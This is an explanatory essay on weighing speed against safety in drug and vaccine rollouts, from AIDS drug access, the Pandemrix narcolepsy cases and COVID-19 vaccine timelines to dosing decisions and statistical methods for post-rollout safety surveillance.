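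Sencer and Millar defend the programme by arguing that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. The programme cost $137 million, far less than a pandemic would have. But they call the decision to start vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate", and admit that having the president launch the programme made it harder to modify or stop. Their defence is strong for buying the vaccine, where the main risk was wasting money, but weaker for injecting it into healthy people when the virus could not be found.

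### AIDS drugs, 1986–1994

The AIDS epidemic had clearly arrived by the mid-1980s. Most patients died within a year or two of diagnosis, and doctors had no drug that worked against HIV, the virus that causes the disease. In 1986, researchers tested AZT, a failed cancer drug, in 282 patients with advanced disease. They stopped the trial early, when 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with only 1 of the 145 on AZT. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987.

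Other drugs were still years from approval. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership of the NIAID*, Fauci, who led the American government's AIDS research, recalls that patients could not get an experimental drug outside a trial and that the FDA then took several years to approve it. Activists, above all the group ACT UP, argued that this timetable was useless to people who would die before it ended, and that such people were entitled to take risks that a healthy person should refuse. They also argued on scientific grounds that patients who could get a drug only by joining a trial had reason to lie about their condition to get in, and to share pills in case some were placebos. Letting desperate people have the drug elsewhere, they said, would leave the trial with participants willing to follow its rules.

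Fauci endorsed the activists' proposal in 1989. Under the "parallel track", people who had no satisfactory treatment and could not join a trial could receive a drug that had passed early safety tests, while controlled trials continued. Thousands received ddI in a similar programme before its approval in 1991. A later early-access programme for stavudine randomised more than 10,000 patients between two doses, which allowed a fair comparison of the doses but could not show whether the drug was better than nothing. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits the activists with speeding up approval by two or more years.

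It was harder to decide whether to give AZT to infected people who still felt well. *The Latest Trends and Evolution of HIV Medication Management* describes an American trial, ACTG 019, in which AZT delayed the onset of AIDS in such people. Researchers stopped that trial early as well, after about a year of follow-up. British, Irish and French researchers continued their own trial, Concorde. They gave AZT to half of 1,749 symptom-free people immediately and to the rest only when their health declined. After three years, 92% of the immediate group and 94% of the deferred group were alive, and 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died.

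The two results are compatible, because HIV becomes resistant to a single drug and a benefit seen at one year can be gone by the third. People treated early in Concorde also kept higher counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, but did not live longer. A regulator who approved early treatment on cell counts alone would have been wrong. Stopping the first AZT trial was a much safer decision, because 19 deaths against 1 is a very large difference in survival, the outcome that matters most, and those patients could not wait three years to learn how long the benefit lasted. *When to start antiretroviral therapy* describes how that success led researchers to expect similar benefits from treatment earlier in the disease, which later trials of AZT alone did not find.

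Concorde was a sound trial, and it showed that one drug was not worth taking early. But its result then misled people in the other direction, and for years it helped to keep them from taking better drugs. According to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, the surprising result was one reason why many scientists, doctors and activists hesitated to support early treatment in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when doctors were using much more effective combinations of drugs. Side effects were another reason. American guidelines had once recommended treatment for people with fewer than 500 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood, but by 2003 they had lowered the threshold to 200. In 2015, a trial of modern combinations in 4,685 people recorded 42 serious illnesses or deaths with immediate treatment and 96 with deferred treatment.

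### Pandemrix, 2009

A new influenza virus spread from Mexico in spring 2009. *History of narcolepsy at Stanford University* describes early reports that 0.4% of patients were dying, which suggested millions of deaths worldwide. European governments ordered Pandemrix, a vaccine containing the adjuvant AS03, an oil-based additive that strengthens the immune response so that each dose needs less viral protein. Trials of AS03 had found acceptable short-term reactions, but safety data on the new vaccine were limited when the rollout began, according to *AS03- and MF59-Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccines in Children*. Manufacturers distributed 31 million doses in Europe.

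In 2010, doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes overwhelming sleepiness and, in many patients, sudden loss of muscle control. Finnish researchers linked new diagnoses to the vaccination records of every child in Finland born from 1991 to 2005. *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence of Childhood Narcolepsy in Finland* reports 9.0 cases per 100,000 vaccinated children per year, compared with 0.7 among the unvaccinated. The main analysis included 46 vaccinated and 7 unvaccinated children with narcolepsy.

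*Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* summarises a pooled analysis from several European countries, which found one extra case of narcolepsy for every 18,400 doses given to children and adolescents. An ordinary vaccine trial would have been too small to detect that. Some of the risk took years to measure after the rollout. In *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*, Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2020) went back to hospital records eight years later, partly because children vaccinated before the age of five might not be diagnosed until they were much older.

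Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Publicity may have led parents and doctors to recognise narcolepsy sooner in vaccinated children, so the Finnish researchers counted only children who had sought help before 16 August 2010, when the news coverage began. The influenza virus itself may instead have been responsible. Doctors in Beijing saw a rise in narcolepsy after the pandemic, although few of their patients had been vaccinated, and *History of narcolepsy at Stanford University* treats the infection as a likely trigger.

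Canada used a very similar vaccine with the same adjuvant. In *Risk of Narcolepsy Associated with Inactivated Adjuvanted (AS03) A/H1N1 (2009) Pandemic Influenza Vaccine in Quebec*, the risk after vaccination was 4.3 times as high by one method, 2.1 times by another and 1.5 times by a third, and only the first result was clearly more than chance. The estimates fell when the researchers looked only at months when the virus was circulating. The province had 24 cases, too few to confirm or exclude a modest risk, but the results make it hard to attribute a risk as large as Finland's to the adjuvant alone. *From discovery to licensure, the Adjuvant System story*, a review of this family of adjuvants, names the viral protein in the vaccine as a possible cause but describes causation as unproven.

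The Finnish data support a stronger conclusion. Pandemrix very probably caused narcolepsy in some genetically susceptible children, perhaps in combination with the infection. Vaccinated and unvaccinated Finnish children lived through the same epidemic, so infection alone cannot easily explain the thirteenfold difference in their rates of narcolepsy. It is still unclear which ingredient of the vaccine was responsible.

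The case for giving children the vaccine weakened as lower estimates of the death rate appeared. If a quarter of them would otherwise have caught influenza, then at the 0.4% death rate reported in spring, a perfect vaccine would have prevented about 18 deaths for each case of narcolepsy. But in December 2009, English researchers estimated that only about 0.011% of children aged 5 to 14 who fell ill were dying. At that rate, the vaccine would have prevented one death for every two cases of narcolepsy, and fewer once the epidemic had passed its peak. As in 1976, ordering the vaccine made sense on the early evidence, but the information that mattered most for its use arrived between the order and the last injections. Vaccines without an adjuvant, which American children received, were an alternative, but they needed more viral protein per dose, so a scarce supply would have covered fewer people.

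### Hindsight and the invisible graveyard

Three of these four histories are mainly about harm from products that people received too soon or too widely. The economist Alex Tabarrok attributes the prominence of such stories to the "invisible graveyard" of people who die unnoticed while waiting for a treatment. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* adds that the agency's reviewers can't be sued over a bad drug, but they can be humiliated in Congress and on television. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, thinks this fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, Alexander blames the agency's mandate more than its staff, because nobody calls for officials to be punished when a life-saving treatment comes late.

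Critics point out that the public has good reason to remember the disasters. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries around 1960, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, but few of them were American because an FDA reviewer kept asking for more data. No one can identify the people a delay protects or the people it kills, and many victims of early approval are just as hard to identify. Cutter's vaccine paralysed children in the arm or leg where they had been injected, which made the cause obvious. If it had merely failed to work, the children who caught polio that summer would have looked like ordinary polio cases. Similarly, when a patient dies on a useless drug while doctors might have been testing a better one, the death is recorded as caused by the disease.

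Officials do not always fear haste more than delay. In 1976, one warned Sencer that if a pandemic struck while the doses sat in storage, people would say "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". Sencer's staff expected blame whatever they did. People with AIDS made deaths from delay highly visible, and the rules changed within a few years. Tabarrok's argument is strongest for diseases whose patients are scattered, unorganised or unaware that a treatment exists. It also shows only which way officials are likely to err. Estimating how many people died because of delay requires knowing which of the delayed drugs worked, and most of the plausible drugs that RECOVERY tested in its first two years were ineffective.

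Case histories are a poor guide to how often haste goes wrong, because historians seldom write about uneventful rollouts. The people who write them also often have a stake in the story. Sencer was defending his own decision, and the health secretary who commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's study had dismissed Sencer. It is also misleading to judge a decision by its outcome. If the chance of a pandemic in 1976 was 10%, a sensible decision to prepare had a 90% chance of ending with unneeded vaccine and an embarrassed government. A fair verdict on the advisers would compare their recommendations with the odds they believed at the time, but they told Neustadt and Fineberg those odds only after everyone knew that the pandemic had not come.

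## COVID-19 vaccines: which steps were shortened and which were skipped

In 1976, American clinics were giving a new swine influenza vaccine about eight months after doctors found the virus, because factories had made influenza vaccines for decades. Nobody had licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus when Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. A nurse in Coventry gave Margaret Keenan the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine 332 days later, on 8 December, as a former health secretary recalled in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). In *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, Hallett, the inquiry's chair, says a new vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years.

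### From genome to first dose

The first two vaccines to succeed in Western trials contain messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions from which the recipient's own cells briefly make the virus's spike protein. The immune system then learns to recognise that protein. These are the main dates in 2020:

| Step | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer injected | 23 April | 16 March |
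| Phase 3 begins | 27 July | 27 July |
| First efficacy result | 9 November | 16 November |
| Application to the FDA | 20 November | 30 November |
| FDA authorisation | 11 December | 18 December |
| First dose outside a trial | 8 December (Britain) | 21 December (United States) |

Much of the work was finished before the pandemic began. Scientists had studied mRNA for three decades, partly in the hope of making cancer vaccines. By 2017, researchers working on MERS had learned how to hold a coronavirus spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies. Moderna and US government scientists therefore settled on a vaccine design two days after the genome was published, and the first volunteer received the vaccine nine weeks later.

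The companies then overlapped steps that usually follow one another. Pfizer put all three phases into a single protocol. Moderna injected its first 45 volunteers before it knew whether the vaccine protected monkeys, and began phase 3 while a 600-person phase 2 trial was still running. This somewhat increased the risk to the early volunteers, but the monkey results came out the same week phase 3 began, before most participants had been injected.

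Manufacturing also started early. By mid-August the American government had ordered 100 million doses from each company, three months before either had an efficacy result. Hallett credits Britain's willingness to pay for vaccines "at risk", even though it knew some would fail.

The epidemic sped up the trials. Pfizer needed about 164 cases of COVID-19 among its 43,000 participants for a final analysis. Infections were rising steeply in the United States, so the number of cases it reported rose from 94 on 9 November to 170 on 18 November.

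British and European regulators began reading Pfizer's data in October, as the company produced them, instead of waiting for a complete application. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December. The FDA took nine days longer, partly because it reanalysed the raw data and held a public meeting of its advisers.

None of this weakened the evidence that the vaccine prevented illness. Of the 170 cases, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, an efficacy of 95%. The trial was at least as large as a typical phase 3 vaccine trial. Regulators did not know how long protection would last, because participants had not been followed for long enough. They also had little evidence on whether the vaccine stopped people from infecting others.

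### The two-month rule

On 6 October 2020, the FDA published its conditions for authorising a COVID-19 vaccine. Companies had to follow phase 3 participants for a median of two months after the last dose, so up to half could have been followed for less time. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) reports that companies also needed safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people and at least five severe cases of COVID-19, and that opposition within the administration had delayed the guidance for several weeks. AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) reports that the White House thought two months unnecessary. President Trump called the rule a "political hit job", since it made a vaccine before the 3 November election very unlikely.

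The FDA had several reasons for requiring this follow-up. Harmful immune reactions to vaccines usually begin within about six weeks. Protection measured just after the second dose might come from a burst of antibodies that soon fades. Officials also wanted to see whether vaccinated people who caught the virus became sicker than others. Krause and Gruber, both senior vaccine officials at the FDA, added in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that public confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were.

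Critics thought many people had died because of the rule. Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022) quotes the economist Garett Jones, who estimated that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. Pfizer had planned a first analysis after 32 cases but dropped the plan after talks with the FDA. For some days, its laboratory left participants' samples in storage. When testing resumed, there were 94 cases. The company then waited another 11 days for the safety data.

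Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022) includes a reply from a journalist who had written a book on the vaccine race. The estimate of 100,000 deaths assumes a delay of six to eight weeks and a rollout by the end of October. The journalist doubted that anyone could have shortened the FDA's review by more than a week, and noted that nobody knows how many doses Pfizer would have had ready in October.

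The estimate is much smaller when the scarcity of doses is taken into account. The first American shipment was 2.9 million doses, more than enough to give every nursing home resident one. More than 5,000 of these residents were dying of COVID-19 each week in December. If all of them had received a first dose 11 days sooner, and it prevented 80% of deaths, about 6,300 people would have lived. If Pfizer had analysed its 32 cases in late October and applied at once, vaccination would have started about 25 days sooner and saved about 14,000 lives, provided the doses existed. The true figure could be higher, because American clinics had used only about a quarter of the doses delivered by the end of December. With an earlier start, they might have learned to work faster sooner, which would have brought the whole campaign forward.

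The benefit of the rule was evidence that protection lasted for at least two months and that no common harm appeared late. The trials were too small to reliably detect rare harms. By the rule of thumb from the first section, following about 19,000 vaccinated people can exclude only harms more common than about one in 6,000. The trials missed both the clotting and the heart inflammation that doctors later linked to some COVID-19 vaccines.

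Marginal Revolution also describes a proposal to let doctors prescribe the vaccine to nursing-home residents while the companies completed their trials. The case for this was stronger than the case for general release in October. Residents had by far the most to gain, and vaccinating them would have left the control arm intact because the trials had enrolled hardly any of them. The main argument against the proposal is that the vaccine had therefore barely been tested in people so frail. After 9 November, with efficacy above 90%, that seems a smaller risk than leaving them unvaccinated.

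### Russia and China

Russia and China allowed vaccines to be used without waiting for phase 3 trials. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after tests in 76 volunteers, and began phase 3 the following month. China allowed the use of a vaccine in its armed forces in June and began giving others to selected workers on 22 July. By November, the Chinese manufacturer Sinopharm said nearly a million people had received its vaccines.

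These vaccines turned out to work. In interim results for Russia's vaccine, published in February 2021, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people caught COVID-19, compared with 62 of 4,902 given a placebo, an efficacy of about 92%. Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published figures and could not get the underlying data, so that estimate is less reliable than Pfizer's. Sinopharm's two vaccines had efficacies of 73% and 78% in a trial held mainly in the United Arab Emirates. Another Chinese vaccine, made by Sinovac, had an efficacy of about 51% among health workers in Brazil.

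But early use brought few benefits. Russia did not begin mass vaccination until 5 December, three days before Britain, so registering the vaccine in August gained Russians almost nothing. In China the virus was so rare by July that hardly any of the people vaccinated would have caught it. Chinese companies had to run their phase 3 trials abroad for the same reason. Sinopharm reported that none of its early recipients had been infected, but this was not evidence of protection, since almost nobody else in China was being infected either.

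A government that released a vaccine before phase 3 results could easily have picked a less effective one. The German company CureVac also used mRNA, and in an early trial its vaccine produced antibody levels similar to those of recovered patients. In phase 3 its efficacy was only 48%. A government that had released it in autumn 2020 on the antibody results would have learned this in June 2021, after giving millions of people a vaccine about half as effective as its rivals.

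### Britain's delayed second doses

Britain departed furthest from the trial evidence after it had authorised vaccines. On 30 December 2020, with infections rising fast, officials decided to give second doses up to 12 weeks after the first, although Pfizer had tested an interval of three weeks. The chief medical officers explained in a letter, reproduced by the Northern Ireland Assembly, that vaccine supply was the main constraint and would remain so through the winter.

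If everyone is at equal risk, giving one dose to two people prevents more illness than giving two doses to one person, provided one dose gives more than half the protection of two. For a vaccine with 95% efficacy after two doses, one dose must therefore be more than 47.5% effective. In Pfizer's trial, efficacy between the doses was 52.4%, but most of the cases among vaccinated people occurred in the first days, before the vaccine could have worked. JCVI's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021), a statement by the government's vaccine advisers, counted only cases from days 15 to 21 and found an efficacy of 89%, with a range of 52% to 97%. For the AstraZeneca vaccine, efficacy from day 22 was 73%.

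Britain was vaccinating the oldest first, so each additional person reached would be a little younger and generally at lower risk. Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*, give an example. Officials could give two doses, with 80% efficacy, to the 500,000 people over 90, or one dose, with 50% efficacy, to the million people over 87. The second plan is better if the additional half million face more than 60% of the risk faced by those over 90. If one dose had 89% efficacy, the second plan would be better even with a far lower risk in the younger group.

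The main uncertainty was how well one dose would protect people after day 21, when nearly all of Pfizer's participants received their second. *Covid-19 vaccination* (2021), an article in *The BMJ*, reported the objections to delaying that dose. Pfizer and BioNTech said they had no data showing that protection lasted. The European Medicines Agency set a limit of 42 days between doses. The British Medical Association called it unfair to cancel appointments already promised to patients, and estimated that contacting 2,000 of them would take five staff about a week. The virologist Paul Bieniasz feared that having millions of partly protected people during a large epidemic would give the virus ideal conditions to evolve resistance.

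Immunologists were less worried. Andrew Pollard, who led the Oxford trials of the AstraZeneca vaccine, noted that longer gaps between doses generally improve the response to the second. In those trials, efficacy after two doses was 65% when they were given more than six weeks apart and 53% when the gap was shorter. However, the trials had not randomly assigned participants to different intervals, and Pfizer had no comparison of intervals for its vaccine.

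The surgeon John Robertson and colleagues asked for a randomised trial of the two schedules. The government did not run one to measure illness, although it would have needed few doses. Suppose that 1% of unvaccinated older people would have fallen ill with COVID-19 over nine weeks, and that one dose was 55% effective and two doses were 90% effective. With 20,000 people on each schedule, about 90 would have fallen ill on the longer schedule and 20 on the shorter one. The trial would have used 20,000 early second doses, when Britain had already vaccinated nearly a million people.

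Researchers had to rely on comparing people who tested positive with people who tested negative. Amirthalingam, Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2021) found in *Serological responses and vaccine effectiveness for extended COVID-19 vaccine schedules in England* that one Pfizer dose was 53% to 58% effective against symptomatic illness after four weeks. This was well below the 89% the advisers had calculated but still above the break-even point, and protection declined only modestly by ten weeks. One AstraZeneca dose was 43% to 55% effective, but effectiveness had fallen to 26% by ten weeks among people aged 50 to 64. Earlier studies had estimated that a single dose of either vaccine was 75% to 85% effective against hospital admission and death.

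Pollard was right about the second dose. Among people who had never been infected, those who waited 65 to 84 days for their second Pfizer injection had about ten times the antibody levels of those who waited 19 to 29 days. They were also better protected against illness.

Keeling and colleagues simulated England's epidemic with the same number of doses per day but only three weeks between first and second doses. The simulation produced 4,600 more deaths by September 2021, or 7,400 if the shorter interval also made the second dose less effective. (The totals in the paper's tables imply larger differences, about 8,100 and 13,700.) The direction of this result is easier to trust than its size, because they assumed that the government would have lifted restrictions on the same dates, whereas more deaths would probably have led it to wait. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of vaccination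 models, describes a US model in which delaying the second dose by at least nine weeks also reduced deaths, although delaying Pfizer's could increase infections if protection from the first dose faded.

In May 2021 JCVI shortened the interval to eight weeks because the Delta variant was spreading. It noted that this was possible only because everyone in the priority groups had already been offered a first dose. Delta had appeared in India before Britain delayed any doses, so it does not support Bieniasz's fear. Delaying second doses was a good decision on the evidence of December 2020, and officials could reverse it within weeks if it went wrong, but leaving out the trial is harder to excuse.

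### Smaller doses

Smaller doses were another way to stretch supplies. Moderna's vaccine used 100 micrograms per dose, but 50 micrograms had produced similar antibody levels in its phase 2 trial. In early January 2021, Moncef Slaoui, who led the American vaccine programme, suggested half doses for adults under 55. The FDA replied the next day that changing doses or schedules was premature and lacked solid evidence.

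Tabarrok, the development economist Michael Kremer and others argued that the agency was comparing the wrong things. If a full dose had 95% efficacy and a half dose 80%, a million full doses would protect 950,000 people, but splitting each dose in two would protect 1.6 million. There was also a precedent from 2016, when health workers in Kinshasa gave more than seven million people a fifth of the usual dose of yellow fever vaccine because there were too few full doses to stop an outbreak.

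In January 2021, nobody knew what antibody level protects against COVID-19, as scientists did for yellow fever. AstraZeneca's trials had just shown that a small comparison of doses can mislead. Because of a measuring error, some volunteers received a half dose first, and efficacy among them was 90%, compared with 62% for two full doses. These volunteers had also waited longer for their second injection, which probably explains much of the difference. By May, researchers had linked antibody levels to efficacy across several vaccines, which made the case for half doses much stronger. Although most of the world was still short of vaccine, no country adopted half doses for its main campaign, and no one ran a large trial to see whether they prevented illness. Moderna later chose 50 micrograms, half its original dose, for its booster.

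### What a week was worth

The best-known estimate is that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to excess deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to estimate transmission in each place over time. They then ran the model again with the same transmission but no vaccine, and counted the additional deaths. When they used officially reported COVID-19 deaths instead of excess deaths, they got 14.4 million.

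Keeping transmission the same is a large assumption. Countries such as Britain relaxed their restrictions because most people had been vaccinated, but in the simulation without a vaccine they relax them anyway, and very many people die. Real governments would have kept some restrictions and people would have stayed at home more, so part of the vaccines' benefit was freedom and income, which the model counts as lives saved. The excess deaths for many poorer countries are estimates from another model, and Watson and colleagues also had to guess which vaccines some countries used.

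Starting each country's vaccination campaign a week earlier would have saved many lives if a wave was about to arrive and few if one had just passed. The benefit of vaccination varied widely over the first year. It was small in the first months, when few people had been vaccinated, then rose with India's Delta wave in spring 2021 and later in rich countries as they reopened. The average of 380,000 deaths averted per week, found by dividing 19.8 million by 52, is therefore a poor estimate of the deaths caused by a week's delay.

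Barnsley and colleagues' simulation of a vaccine in 100 days, described earlier, is closer to the right question. In it, starting vaccination 232 days earlier averted 8.3 million deaths. This also gives an average for each week gained, about 250,000 deaths averted, or 175,000 if governments had reopened sooner.

In the poorest countries, the date of authorisation hardly mattered because they were still waiting for deliveries long after regulators had finished. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented about 180,000 deaths there in the whole year, and that meeting WHO's target of fully vaccinating 40% of people would have prevented another 200,000.

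### Vaccinating the placebo group

When regulators authorised the vaccines, tens of thousands of trial participants were still on placebo. Krause and Gruber had warned in October that emergency use could interfere with long-term assessment. The medical journalist Rita Rubin, quoted by Drug Discovery and Development, asked why anyone would stay in a trial when they could get vaccinated outside it.

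Participants on placebo had a strong claim to the vaccine because they had taken a risk for others' benefit, and some, such as nurses and 75-year-olds, could now get it outside the trial. Experts convened by WHO replied that, while doses were scarce, participants who were not yet eligible lost nothing by staying on placebo. This was a good argument for keeping a healthy 30-year-old on placebo, but it didn't apply to a nurse who was already eligible.

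In December 2020, the statistician Steven Goodman proposed a compromise to the FDA's advisers. Every participant would get two more injections, with the placebo group receiving the vaccine and the vaccine group receiving a placebo, and nobody would be told which they were getting. Everyone would then be protected, and researchers could still compare people vaccinated in summer with people vaccinated in winter. If the earlier group began to fall ill more often, that would show protection was fading. Neither company adopted the plan. They told participants what they had received and offered the vaccine to the placebo group, nearly all of whom had taken it by spring.

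In Pfizer's trial results up to March 2021, efficacy was 96% in the first two months after the second dose, 90% in the next two and 84% after that. Continuing the comparison with placebo could have revealed more about this decline, but by then few participants remained on placebo. When Delta arrived that summer, officials had to use records of who fell ill in Israel and elsewhere to judge how fast protection was fading. The first people vaccinated in those places were also the oldest and frailest. That September, Krause and Gruber were among the scientists who argued that this evidence did not justify boosters for everyone. Goodman's design might have settled much of the dispute, but it would have been less useful for detecting slow-acting harms because no unvaccinated group would have remained.

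The FDA told its advisers that it expected about six months of follow-up for full approval, as Drug Discovery and Development reports, but it did not commit to a clear minimum. *Covid-19 vaccines*, an article in *The BMJ*, reports that one adviser, Cody Meissner, asked at the 10 December meeting when the safety and efficacy data might be enough. The agency approved Pfizer's vaccine the following August on about six months of data, much of it collected after people in the placebo group had started getting the vaccine.

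### Stricter American rules and the British inquiry

In May 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of vaccines, Vinay Prasad, announced that the agency would require more evidence before approving COVID-19 vaccines for healthy younger people. Companies would have to show in a placebo-controlled trial that the vaccine prevented illness. For people over 65 or with a condition that raised their risk, antibody levels would still be enough. Makary and Prasad argued that nearly everyone now had some immunity, that nobody knew how much a further dose helped a healthy adult, and that many European countries already offered boosters only to older people and those at high risk. In August the FDA limited the new season's vaccines to the higher-risk groups.

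Many doctors objected that the virus changes every year, so a trial's results might apply to a version that had already disappeared. They also worried that healthy people who wanted a vaccine, including those living with someone frail, would find it harder to get one. In December 2025, twelve former FDA commissioners criticised plans to extend similar demands to other vaccines, arguing that immune responses had long been a reliable basis for updating a vaccine already known to work.

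How reasonable the demand is depends on what the trial must measure. If 5% of healthy adults fall ill with COVID-19 in a season and the vaccine halves that, a trial with fewer than 3,000 participants could reliably show the effect. If one in 10,000 is hospitalized, a trial would need more than a million participants to show that the vaccine halves that rate. The smaller trial is feasible, and requiring it fits the principle that the standard of proof should be stricter when the disease is less dangerous to the people being treated. The same principle is a reason not to make this demand in the first year of a new pandemic.

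Britain's inquiry approved of the speed of the original vaccine rollout. *Module 4 Report* (Hallett, 2026), published in April after hearings that began in January 2025, found that the vaccines had gone through rigorous trials and that officials had identified safety concerns quickly. Hallett wants future plans to include paying for many candidates before results are in, approving trials faster, and authorising vaccines faster without compromising safety. These are mostly the time-saving measures that cost money but did not weaken the evidence.

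Hallett was more critical of what happened to people injured by the vaccines, and called for reform of the scheme that compensates them. Another of her five recommendations was to give regulators up-to-date patient data from all four UK nations, so they could monitor a new vaccine's effects more quickly. The government replied on 16 October in the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026).

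## Monitoring safety after a rapid rollout

Statisticians call the first section's rule of thumb about unseen harms the rule of three. It follows from a short calculation.

If a harm strikes each recipient with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* recipients escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the highest plausible value of *p* is the one that would make such a lucky result happen only 5% of the time:

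(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of *n* people given a treatment suffers a particular harm, the risk *p* of that harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this when they read that an operation has had no complications. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in its main trial, too few to rule out a harm that affects one person in 7,500, even if none of them experienced it.

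Even when a trial records a rare event, the numbers are hard to interpret. Four people in Pfizer's vaccine group developed Bell's palsy, a usually temporary facial paralysis, compared with none in the placebo group. If the vaccine had no effect on the condition, all four cases would still fall in the vaccine group one time in 16.

A trial with two months of follow-up cannot detect harms that first appear in the third month, however many people take part. A rapid rollout can reach millions of people before such a harm is discovered, as happened with narcolepsy after the 2009 influenza vaccine.

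### Reports, background rates and health records

The first warning of a rare harm usually comes from doctors and patients who report illnesses after vaccination, through systems such as the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in the United States or the Yellow Card scheme in Britain. The physician Jake Scott describes what VAERS can and cannot show in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an October 2026 CIDRAP opinion article about plans by HHS, the US health department. VAERS staff accept every report without judging the cause, and vaccination did not cause most of the reported events. Reports increase when a vaccine is in the news. VAERS also has no count of people vaccinated, so it usually cannot show how often an event occurs.

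Reports of illness after vaccination can give a useful warning before researchers confirm a risk. In July 1999, 15 reports of blocked bowels in vaccinated infants led American officials to recommend postponing use of a new rotavirus vaccine. Researchers then compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants and confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

To judge whether a number of reports is unusual, researchers compare it with the number they would expect by coincidence:

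expected cases = people vaccinated × background rate per year × days of follow-up ÷ 365

In March 2021, German officials compared the reported number of clots in the veins that drain the brain with the number expected by chance. About 1.6 million people in Germany had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, and doctors had reported seven cases. If such clots normally affect 1.5 people in 100,000 each year, about 0.9 cases would be expected within 14 days of vaccination. Rounding the expected number up to one, the probability of seven or more cases is about 1 in 12,000. Background rates are often uncertain, but even if the true rate had been twice as high, the probability would have been about 1 in 220.

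Whether a vaccine appears to raise the risk of clots depends on which clots researchers count. European regulators first looked at clots of all kinds. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events* (2021) lists 30 cases from the European Economic Area, where nearly five million people had received the vaccine. If one adult in 1,000 has a clot each year, about 190 of those people would be expected to have one within two weeks of vaccination. The 30 cases looked reassuring, but mainly because doctors rarely report ordinary clots. On 18 March the agency reported 12 cases of brain-vein clots in people under 50, when it had expected 1.35.

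Researchers depend less on voluntary reports if they link vaccination records to hospital records. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes the best-known American system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC and several health insurers set up in 1990. Linked records supply both the cases and the number of people vaccinated. Researchers can also compare each patient's risk just after a dose with their risk at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as chronic illness.

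In British records covering 5.6 million vaccinated people, *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2* found 16 brain-vein clots after a first AstraZeneca dose, where researchers expected four. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* covered 2.53 million first doses in Scotland but only six such clots after vaccination, too few to settle whether vaccination raised the risk. It also found signs of a link between AstraZeneca's vaccine and clots in arteries, but the link weakened when researchers compared patients with themselves at different times. The people who got the vaccine may have been less healthy to begin with.

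Changes in record-keeping can also make safety data misleading. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test in which an old whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what trials had found. The recorded seizure rate had changed over the years, probably because clinics were collecting more data.

### Checking every week without raising false alarms

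Officials want to check the data every week, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. If researchers test accumulating data 50 times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%.

The team behind the Vaccine Safety Datalink borrowed a solution from factory quality control and developed it into the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each check, researchers calculate how much better a raised risk explains the data than the background rate does. For counts of cases, the formula is:

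score = observed × ln(observed ÷ expected) − (observed − expected)

The score is zero if there are no more cases than expected. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, researchers fix a critical value before they start, high enough to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% across all the planned checks. If one case is expected every four weeks and researchers plan to watch for 40 weeks, the critical value is about 3.5.

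| Week | Expected cases | Observed cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 3.9 |

This system raises the alarm in week 12. A single ordinary test would have raised it in week 10, so in this example avoiding false alarms adds a two-week delay. For a very rare illness the delay can be negligible. Germany's seven cases, where one was expected, give a score of 7.6, and five cases would have been enough to raise the alarm.

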